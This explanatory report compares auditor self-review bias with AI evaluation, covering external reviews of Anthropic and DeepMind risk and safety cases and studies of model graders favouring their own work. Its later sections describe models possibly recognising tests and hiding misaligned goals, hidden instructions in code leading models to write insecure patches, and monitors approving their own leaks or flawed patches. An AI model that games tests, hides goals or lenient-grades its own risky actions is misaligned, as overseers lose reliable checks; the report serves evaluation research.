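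In a wider sample of 3,465 misstatements from 2000 to 2013, errors lasted 9.4% less time when the auditor had served for three years or fewer than when it had served for four to ten, and 6.4% longer when it had served for eleven or more. These figures are adjusted for differences between companies, such as size. The amount a company paid its auditor for other services was not significantly related to how long its errors lasted, so this study also found no significant evidence of the effect that the Sarbanes-Oxley bans were meant to prevent.

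Replacing only the partner in charge of an audit provides a different kind of evidence, because the firm keeps the client and the fee. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found that companies were no more or less likely to misstate their accounts after a change of partner, but that they discovered and announced more restatements. This pattern fits the self-review explanation well, because the new partner finds other people's errors without preventing new ones. However, other researchers studying a large cross-section of US listed companies found no evidence that audits get worse during a partner's term, and little sign that they improve after a change of partner.

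PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), a short paper by staff of the US audit regulator, reports that between 2005 and 2024, an average of 29% of companies announcing a serious restatement had changed auditor in the year before. The annual rate among companies generally was 11%. The difference is hard to interpret because new auditors may have found their predecessors' mistakes, but companies in trouble may also tend to lose their auditors.

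### When knowing the earlier work helps

People who review work they already know are usually defended on the grounds that they understand it, and evidence from auditing supports this. Companies that buy tax services from their auditor restate their accounts less often, and *The Effects of Jointly Provided Tax Services and Auditor Size on Restatements* (2015) describes earlier research that also concluded that what a firm learns while doing a client's taxes improves its audit. Other explanations are possible, such as better-run companies choosing to buy both services together. There is also some evidence that the benefit depends on the size of the fee, with companies that pay their auditors small tax fees correcting errors sooner and those that pay large ones correcting them later.

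Most studies also link longer auditor service to better audits, as Singer and Zhang acknowledge, although their own results suggest the opposite. The studies they review associate short service with more restatements and fraudulent reporting. At one large firm, internal assessors rated first-year audits of listed companies lower than later ones. Singer and Zhang reply that much of this could be reverse causation, since companies with poor accounts change auditors more often.

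That reply doesn't work where the law forces companies to change auditors. Italy has required companies to do so since 1975, and one study there found that the quality of accounts appeared lower in the first three years after a change. A study of South Korea and Brazil found that quality improved after those countries introduced compulsory rotation. The measures of quality in this research are crude, and a 2014 review concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say whether compulsory rotation helps or harms.

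The two sets of findings may be compatible. Someone who knows a system well will find many faults faster than a stranger would, but will struggle to find those that come from their own assumptions. Tarn's evaluation team would be the best people to spot a broken exercise, but they might be the least likely to notice that the exercises measured the wrong thing.

### Bias without bad faith

Moore and colleagues think that most compromised auditors don't know they are compromised. Even when they are trying to be fair, people with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and scrutinise the evidence against it more closely. Professionals are susceptible too, and tend to deny it. The researchers call this process "moral seduction" because it is gradual.

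In later experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party was alone enough to shift people's private and public judgements. This happened even when participants had clear incentives to be objective, which suggests they believed what they were saying.

Escalation of commitment, people's tendency to persist with a course of action because they chose it, is the part of the theory closest to self-review. Moore and colleagues use it to suggest how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. In the first year, an auditor lets through a practice on the edge of what the rules allow. Objecting the next year would mean explaining why the practice was acceptable before, so the auditor accepts something slightly worse. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will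 fix it, and by the fourth the auditor and client are both hiding what they did in earlier years. Tarn could drift in the same way if it judged each new model against the last one it released.

This four-year sequence is a hypothesis. The research behind it, which goes back to Staw's work in 1976, is about persisting with a decision, whereas a reviewer has the slightly different task of judging whether the decision was sound. The research is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

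Two findings complicate the remedy. Making people answer for a decision they have already taken can make them more defensive, because they look for reasons to justify it, especially when they answer to clients or superiors whose views they know. Moore and colleagues suggest making reviewers accountable to experts whose respect they need and whose opinions they can't easily guess. People also indulge their biases more readily when approving someone else's proposal than when making their own, so an independent reviewer whose only task is to accept or reject a developer's finished argument may approve too much.

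The theory has critics. In an exchange in the same journal, Nelson argued, according to opponents, for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. Others have pointed out that lawsuits and loss of reputation give auditors good reason to be careful. Moore and colleagues think those threats are too distant to outweigh the daily wish to keep a client happy, but they concede that the evidence on consulting fees is disputed and the evidence on clients' power to dismiss auditors is only indirect.

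*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) argued that auditors can't stay impartial when they are closely involved with a client. Duflo and colleagues present their Gujarat experiment partly as a test of whether incentives can overcome such ties. Evidently they can, since the same audit firms reported differently under different rules. But many of the Gujarat auditors probably knew their figures were false, and so could stop lying once it stopped being profitable. A bonus for accuracy may not change the reports of auditors who sincerely misread the evidence.

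### What carries over to AI staff

These effects probably run in the same direction for a developer's employees, because the psychology is not specific to accountants. An evaluator's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that an evaluation is sound. A newcomer will probably find some errors that the original team missed, but miss others that the team would have caught.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI evaluation. The 80% fall in false reports was possible because so many reports in Gujarat were false to begin with, and there is no reason to think that AI evaluators fabricate results on that scale. Their incentives also differ. An employee with shares isn't competing for next year's contract, but may have much more money at stake than an auditor does. Some people join safety teams because they are afraid of the technology, which could lead them to judge it more harshly. None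 of these studies measured people with these incentives.

AI development also moves faster than financial reporting. Errors at Andersen's former clients lasted through almost three annual reports, first under Andersen and then under the new auditor, and a developer could release several models in that time. The time a new evaluator needs to learn a system is a bigger problem when that system may be obsolete within months.

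Teams that check their own employer's work are perhaps the closest parallel to a developer's evaluation staff. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one credit rating agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. The size of their disagreement also predicted later downgrades. So people at the same firm can differ a good deal in accuracy depending on their role. Andersen also had an internal group to hold its auditors to the highest standards. According to Moore and colleagues, the firm's leaders overruled that group's recommendations about the Enron account.

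## Comparing developers' conclusions with outside re-examination

The most direct check on self-review in AI is to give a developer's evidence to outsiders and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Few outsiders have been able to do this. The main cases come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and most concern Anthropic's risk reports.

An outside reviewer can disagree with a developer even when the developer has judged its own work correctly. If an outsider decides that Tarn's model is over the threshold, Tarn's staff may have overlooked a fault in their own exercises, or their wish to launch may have swayed them. But the outsider may have defined the threshold differently, or 17 exercises out of 40 may be too close to call. The pattern of disagreements can help separate these explanations. Developer errors in both directions suggest self-review, while errors that mostly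 make the model look safer suggest self-interest. If the two sides differ only in method, they should agree once they use the same definitions. If the evidence is ambiguous, outsiders should disagree with each other about as much as with the developer.

Agreement between a developer and an outside reviewer can also mislead, because a reviewer who works from the developer's figures will reproduce any errors in them. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee) and on what it knew about earlier models. It added a small number of its own tests over ten working days. If Anthropic had run some of the 212 benchmarks badly, METR might well have missed the errors.

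### Agreement on Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the sabotage risk from two of its models was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. METR welcomed the exercise but warned that the practices used in it wouldn't be adequate if a developer tried to game the review.

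Anthropic made the same claim about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the reviewers read the unredacted text and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. They then rated each of Anthropic's main claims on how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported the claim, and whether they agreed with it. The ratings below are for the version of 3 March.

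| Anthropic's claims | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Significant issues with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two overall conclusions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Nine claims about routes from sabotage to catastrophe | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Four general reasons to think the risk is low | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

METR fully or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15 claims, including the main one, but found significant issues with the reasoning behind seven. The one claim it did not even mostly agree with was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR accepted that the tests had found no evidence of such goals, but was unsure whether they would have detected them, partly because the model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, and partly because people had since seen it misbehave in minor ways that the tests had missed.

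Anthropic's account of its results held up well, better than its account of how good its tests were, which is roughly the pattern one would expect from self-review. But this is only one claim, and real uncertainty explains it almost as easily, since a model's awareness of being tested would be a problem for an outside tester too.

Anthropic wrote in the report that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had mistakes nobody had caught. Self-interest is a poor explanation for this error, which made Anthropic's product look more dangerous.

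One reason to be careful about how much METR's agreement proves is that some of it depended on information that isn't in Anthropic's report, so a reader with only the report had less reason to be convinced than METR did. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training environments rewarded power-seeking. METR first rated the lack of information about this scan as a significant issue, then lowered that rating after Anthropic described the results and the human checks behind them. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments.

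The second reason is that METR had evidence Anthropic couldn't have had when it decided to release Opus 4.6. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's conclusion was right than that Anthropic's evaluation had justified the conclusion before the release.

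### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR was much more critical of another Anthropic document from the same period, the February 2026 risk report. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's tests could no longer settle the question because Opus 4.6 was scoring near the top of them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about what the model could do.

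METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, since even if 16 randomly chosen people all say no, as many as 17% of their colleagues could plausibly think otherwise. METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the survey and to answer options that were too coarse, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no".

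METR also objected to Anthropic's question, which was whether the model could fully automate research. AI could speed up research a great deal before then, and that might be dangerous too. More careful surveying wouldn't have fixed this problem. Tarn's threat team made a similar mistake when it considered only a lone amateur.

Most of the faults are ordinary mistakes in survey design that people with no stake in the answer make all the time, so self-review is not needed to explain them, even though the employees were judging their own company's model. The miscounted answer happened to be reassuring, but a single mistake is very weak evidence of motive. It is more telling that an outsider objected to it, because spotting it took no special expertise, and Anthropic's staff had the answers and presumably read the report before it was published.

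METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field supported it. Anthropic was probably right, but it lacked good grounds for being so sure. Evidence of the same quality would look equally reassuring if the conclusion were wrong, which should worry anyone who has to rely on the next report. METR wrote a second review to cover Anthropic's planned revisions, but it recommends reading the first, which assesses the report as METR originally received it.

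### Whether research had doubled in speed

Anthropic had changed the criterion by August 2026, when its next *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D", which a doubling in the pace of progress can trigger. According to Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity and took no part in its investigation.

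According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. The company's best task-based tests had saturated.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

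The gap between the public and private versions is the most revealing part of the case. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary, describes it as follows:

| Source of the estimate | How much AI had sped up Anthropic's research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
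| METR's calculation from a leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

The public statement was technically consistent with the private estimate, because 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure a company's research speed to within a few hundredths, and according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Park (2026) similarly reports in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a detailed Korean summary of METR's work, that METR thought the public version played down the evidence for acceleration.

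Self-review can't easily explain this gap. A company that misjudges its own work will make the same mistake in both versions, but Anthropic had recognised the possibility and left it out of the public version. Self-interest is a more likely explanation, since crossing the threshold would have been awkward. The omission could also have been innocent. Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high, so "not yet" may have been an honest summary of what it believed, and it keeps some details out of public reports to avoid helping competitors. Still, a regulator who had only the public sentence wouldn't have known how close to the threshold the company thought it was.

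Some of the disagreement about the threshold itself comes from different definitions of acceleration. METR treats acceleration as a ratio of two growth rates. If a score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the acceleration is 2. For something that multiplies each year, the ratio is between the logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Park gives METR's example of a hypothetical quantity that used to double every year, now grows ninefold, and would have tripled without AI. Its acceleration is ln 9 / ln 2, or about 3.2, compared with the past, and ln 9 / ln 3, or exactly 2, compared with what would have happened without AI.

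Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace of research with the past pace, but its public statement seems to have used a different baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That could have been true even if Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

### How fast METR thinks Anthropic is moving

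METR also published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and requested internal data item by item. Anthropic turned down a few requests and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

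The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

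Adding models from other developers to the analysis lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader who re-plotted METR's graph (dprkay, 2026) found another pattern that fitted quite well, a one-off jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.

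Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

The threshold is 2 and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so nobody inside or outside Anthropic could say with confidence whether the company had crossed it. The estimate also describes October, three months after the models in the August report, and progress may have sped up in between. Real uncertainty therefore explains most of the disagreement about whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR's staff didn't all agree. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic wrote in a stock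 market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders can also start out less alarmed than the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's published estimates were already higher, at 1.5 or more in one system card and about 1.7 in another. METR reached 1.9 only after it could include models that Anthropic hadn't released. The outsiders were independent throughout, but until they saw the company's data, their expectations were further from its private estimate than its published figures were.

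### A safety case from Google DeepMind

Anthropic invited METR in, but outsiders can also review a developer's argument with almost no help from the developer. Six people did this with the safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review took about four person-months. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

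DeepMind wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Its argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Tests on stand-in tasks show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

Barrett and colleagues praised the clarity of this argument, but their strongest objection was to its first part. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause such harm. It labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph of assertion, and they offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the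 security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks were enough to cause the damage without any stealth.

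CrowdStrike is the better of the two examples because Knight Capital's losses fall well short of severe harm as the reviewers defined it. DeepMind hadn't defined the term, so the reviewers chose a definition that starts at losses of $1 billion. Both events show that ordinary oversight can fail badly, but they were accidents, and a model that set out to cause harm might attract suspicion in ways that an honest mistake doesn't.

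Authors tend to overlook assumptions in their own work that seem too obvious to need evidence, so this objection fits self-review quite well. The other criticisms have more to do with method or access. The reviewers faulted DeepMind for departing from a particular format for safety cases, but a sound argument could also depart from it. They also found no description of which tools the model had or which staff would use it, though DeepMind may have had one that it didn't publish. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. Their review therefore weakens DeepMind's argument without showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

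The reviewers have a small self-review problem too. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method they used, and the team concluded that the method had worked. However, they also reported that one part of the exercise, a formal weighing of the evidence, produced nothing directly useful.

### Who chooses what outsiders review

These cases are not a random sample. Anthropic decides which of its reports METR may see in full, and outsiders could review DeepMind's safety case only because DeepMind had published it. According to the August 2026 commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of that month's report. METR later reviewed parts of the report at different depths. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the section on misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's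 Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal text and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

Developers that expect a bad review have a reason not to invite one, so the published reviews probably make developers' conclusions look more reliable than they are across the industry. Counting criticisms would also mislead, because Anthropic would look worse than a company that has never let an outsider check its work. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues used random re-checks to estimate how often the auditors were wrong. Nobody picks AI developers' risk reports at random for re-examination, so there is no comparable error rate for them.

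## When a model grades its own or a sibling's work

Grader models are much easier to check than risk reports. Researchers can show a grader thousands of answers whose quality they already know, change only who wrote them, and count the mistakes. A grader has no financial stake in the developer or friendships with the team, so these experiments come closer to isolating the effect of self-review than studies of auditors could. The experiments have found less favouritism than early work suggested, but also some serious failures that a developer's ordinary tests can miss.

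### What the grader receives and returns

Developers use grader models because an evaluation can produce far more text than people have time to read. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) point out that language models come close to human raters' judgements on various tasks and can handle much more material. Some developers also use models as monitors to decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe enough to go ahead. Often the agent and the monitor are the same model. For example, a coding agent may write a change to a program and then review it.

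A grader usually receives instructions, the material to judge and a marking guide. In an experiment in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), the grader received a description of a software fault, a proposed patch (a code change meant to fix the fault) and a ten-point scale. A score of 1 or 2 meant that the patch was fundamentally wrong, and 9 or 10 meant that it should pass every test. The grader returned a score and a short explanation. Other graders pick the better of two answers or return a verdict such as "approve" or "block".

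Graders also make mistakes unrelated to authorship. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time and the much weaker Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. Researchers therefore have to run each comparison in both orders to measure favouritism.

A lenient grader can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the test measures. If Tarn had used a sibling of its new model to mark the 40 hacking exercises, a lenient sibling would have counted too many as solved and made the model look more dangerous. In a test of whether the model deceives its users, the same leniency would make it look safer.

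### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. A high score alone doesn't prove self-preference, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* surveys the research on this question. It includes a study of strong graders on tasks with checkable answers, where most of the apparent self-preference was warranted because the graders' answers were right.

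One can deal with this by using only cases where a trusted reference, such as an answer key, shows that the grader's own answer was worse. But a model that couldn't answer a question correctly may also be unable to recognise the correct answer, and would then choose its own wrong answer fairly often without favouring itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) therefore adds a comparison with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

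Suppose a grader and another model get the same 100 questions wrong. A researcher pairs each of their wrong answers with a correct one from a third model, which makes 200 pairs, and asks the grader to choose the better answer in each pair.

| Who wrote the wrong answer | Pairs | Times the grader chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The grader itself | 100 | 40 |
| Another model | 100 | 32 |

The grader's self-preference is 40% minus 32%, or 8 percentage points. About 32 of the 40 mistakes in its own favour would probably have happened whoever had written the answer, so a researcher who looked only at the first row would overstate the bias fivefold. Even the 8-point gap could be due to chance. If the two rows are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, and a gap of this size would need roughly 275 pairs in each row to be statistically significant.

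Another way to hold quality fixed is to keep the answer the same and change the grader. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for answers to medical questions, and all eight graders ranked their own answers higher than outside graders ranked them. However, a model that has learned something false about a drug will probably repeat the error in its answer and then mark it as correct when grading. It would rank the answer higher than outside graders do even if it could not recognize the answer as its own. The two methods therefore measure somewhat different things, which helps explain why their results look so different.

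### Recognising its own text

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. All three tended to prefer their own summaries. GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

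The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and both became more than 90% accurate. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Training the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of summaries or counting vowels, produced results that fit the same linear trend, which suggests the pattern wasn't a side effect of one kind of training. The researchers warned that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

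Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the summary comparisons with their extra control, and the result for GPT-4 reversed. By this measure, GPT-4 rated its own inferior summaries lower than those of other models. On one set of articles, it gave its own an average 47% chance of being the better summary, compared with about 70% for other models'. On a second set, the figures were 49% and 67%.

That result has weaknesses too. The researchers used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior, after checking its instructions against a small number of human judgements. If GPT-5 favoured the same kinds of summary as its sibling GPT-4, it would have labelled GPT-4's summaries inferior only when they were conspicuously bad, and GPT-4 could then have rejected them easily. The two sets also contained only 59 and 104 such summaries. The early evidence for self-preference in summaries is therefore weaker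 than it looked, but this re-examination doesn't settle whether models prefer their own summaries.

### How much remains after controlling for quality

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that only 10.4% of the self-preference reported with earlier methods exceeded their control. The remaining 90% or so came from graders that were bad at judging questions they had got wrong. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

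The remaining effect almost vanished on average in one set of mathematics problems, but in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, several models still clearly favoured their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being right and other models' wrong answers about 43%. Larger models tended to show more self-preference, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. Most of the models in the study are well behind the ones developers now use.

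The direction of the bias also varies between graders. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 graders on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias towards its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own. A developer therefore can't assume that its grader is too generous, and can't correct every grader by the same amount.

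Tasks with checkable answers leave less room for bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no effect in four models that revised text to meet instructions a program could verify. The survey in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) includes a similar null result from Guey and Bougault, who used a program to decide which answers were valid. But their test couldn't rule out effects of up to 13 percentage points, enough to matter in a close case like Tarn's.

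A detailed marking guide may not help as much as one would expect, because the grader still has to decide whether the work meets each criterion. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that when the guide was removed completely, self-preference persisted in seven of the eight graders and was no weaker than before. The paper also cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective marking criteria.

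Even a strong model's work doesn't always deserve a high mark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports tests of six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model that gave its own work on these tasks a passing grade would have been too generous. But that alone wouldn't show self-preference, because the model might have passed equally flawed work by others.

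### Favour towards siblings

A developer might try to avoid self-preference by having another of its models do the grading, but several studies suggest that this only partly works. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined how four models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, scored one another's text about images. Nine of the 12 scores favoured the related model. This is only suggestive, because 12 coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and others that also found favouritism within model families.

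The most relevant example for safety is *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle risks to children. It used graders from several model families to decide whether each response was acceptable, then estimated whether graders treated their own family's responses differently, after allowing for differences in how strict the graders were and how well the models responded. Individual graders did seem to favour models from their own family, but correcting for this left the models in broadly the same order.

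That is more reassuring for someone who wants to know which model is safest than for a developer who has to decide whether a model meets a threshold. Tarn's decision depended on whether its model solved 20 exercises, and a grader could shift every model's score by four without changing the models' ranking.

Models in the same family usually share an ancestor, training data and the methods that shaped their style, so comparing families can't show which of these leads a grader to favour its own family's work. The cause matters to a developer choosing a grader, because an older model from the same company may have a different ancestor but much of the same data, while a rival's model may have learned partly from text that the developer's models wrote.

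Some of models' apparent preference for text from their own family may be a wider preference for model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* compared how different models chose among texts by different models. It found that they generally preferred model-written text, but detected no extra preference for a model's own. It also describes work by Ross and colleagues on the web content that AI systems prefer, in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of their preference rules. In the older summary experiments, the three models tested all showed the strongest self-preference when the alternative was a summary by a person.

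### When an action appears to be the model's own

Most of these experiments compare different pieces of text. Khullar and colleagues instead kept the text the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They found that a model rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model itself took it, which they call self-attribution bias.

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. The researchers compared three arrangements:

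- **Baseline:** the user presents a patch in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the patch appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model writes a patch and rates it in a single reply.

Researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the coding tests, the models wrote patches for real software faults, and the researchers ran the software's own tests to see which ones worked. In the baseline, the models rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. That rate fell to 92% when the patch was in the previous turn and 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. The bias raised ratings most for failing patches, where accuracy mattered most.

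The effect on safety judgements could be larger. In one setting, the researchers hid instructions in the code that led models to write insecure patches. A monitor was five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be the monitor's own. In another, a model working as an office assistant could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

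Giving models more room to reason before answering didn't consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written a patch created little bias. When only the stated author changed, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

The experiments were limited to short, simple tasks, and the researchers could do little to study models that had misbehaved of their own accord during a long task. This form of the bias is fairly easy to avoid by moving the action into a new conversation. If Tarn had a grader mark saved transcripts in new conversations, self-attribution would probably be a small problem. It would be a bigger one if Tarn asked an agent at the end of a task whether it had done anything dangerous.

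### Why a fixed set of examples can miss the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions, which they can label once and reuse for every new monitor. These actions usually come from other models or from people. A developer can insert each action into the conversation as though the monitor had just taken it, ask the monitor to rate it, and compare the rating with the label.

Khullar and colleagues found that this procedure made monitors look almost perfect in the coding tests. When the patches came from another model, the monitor ranked a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time, even in the arrangements that had caused trouble before. The bias was concentrated in cases where a model rated patches it had actually written. Evidently the monitor is also affected by something in the text of its own patches that another model's patches lack.

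The developer might then block any patch that scores below 4. In the fixed collection, bad patches score 2 or 3 and the monitor blocks them. When the monitor later grades its own patches, some equally bad ones score 5 and get through. The test results were correct for the fixed collection, but that collection included none of the monitor's own patches.

A fixed collection can sometimes reveal the bias. The researchers' 200 computer-use scenarios, which included phishing emails and fake virus warnings, contained no actions by the models under test, yet ratings still shifted in some of them. A developer learns much more from finding bias this way than from finding none.

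The researchers also warn against assuming that a monitor is colluding with itself when it approves its own dangerous actions. People worry about such collusion in models with hidden goals, but the bias appeared in models that were very unlikely to have any such plan. A developer that has ruled out scheming therefore can't conclude that its monitor is impartial, and an outsider shouldn't treat a monitor's leniency as proof of scheming.

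### Recognition, shared taste and shared blind spots

A grader can score its own developer's models too highly for at least three reasons. It may recognise the work as its own, favour the style, or have the same knowledge gap as the model that made the mistake. These reasons have different consequences for the choice of grader.

| Mechanism | Would a sibling grader have the same problem? | Would another developer's grader? |
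|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Less often | Rarely |
| Shared taste | Probably | Often, if it likes AI-written text in general |
| Shared blind spots | Probably | Sometimes |

Recognition, if it includes self-attribution, most closely resembles the human habit of defending a decision because one made it. Khullar and colleagues draw that comparison and cite the 1976 research by Staw that Moore and colleagues used to explain Andersen's behaviour at Enron. They also describe a study by Tsui and others in which models corrected errors in other people's text but left identical errors in their own. The models were evidently able to find such errors, so a lack of ability can't explain the difference.

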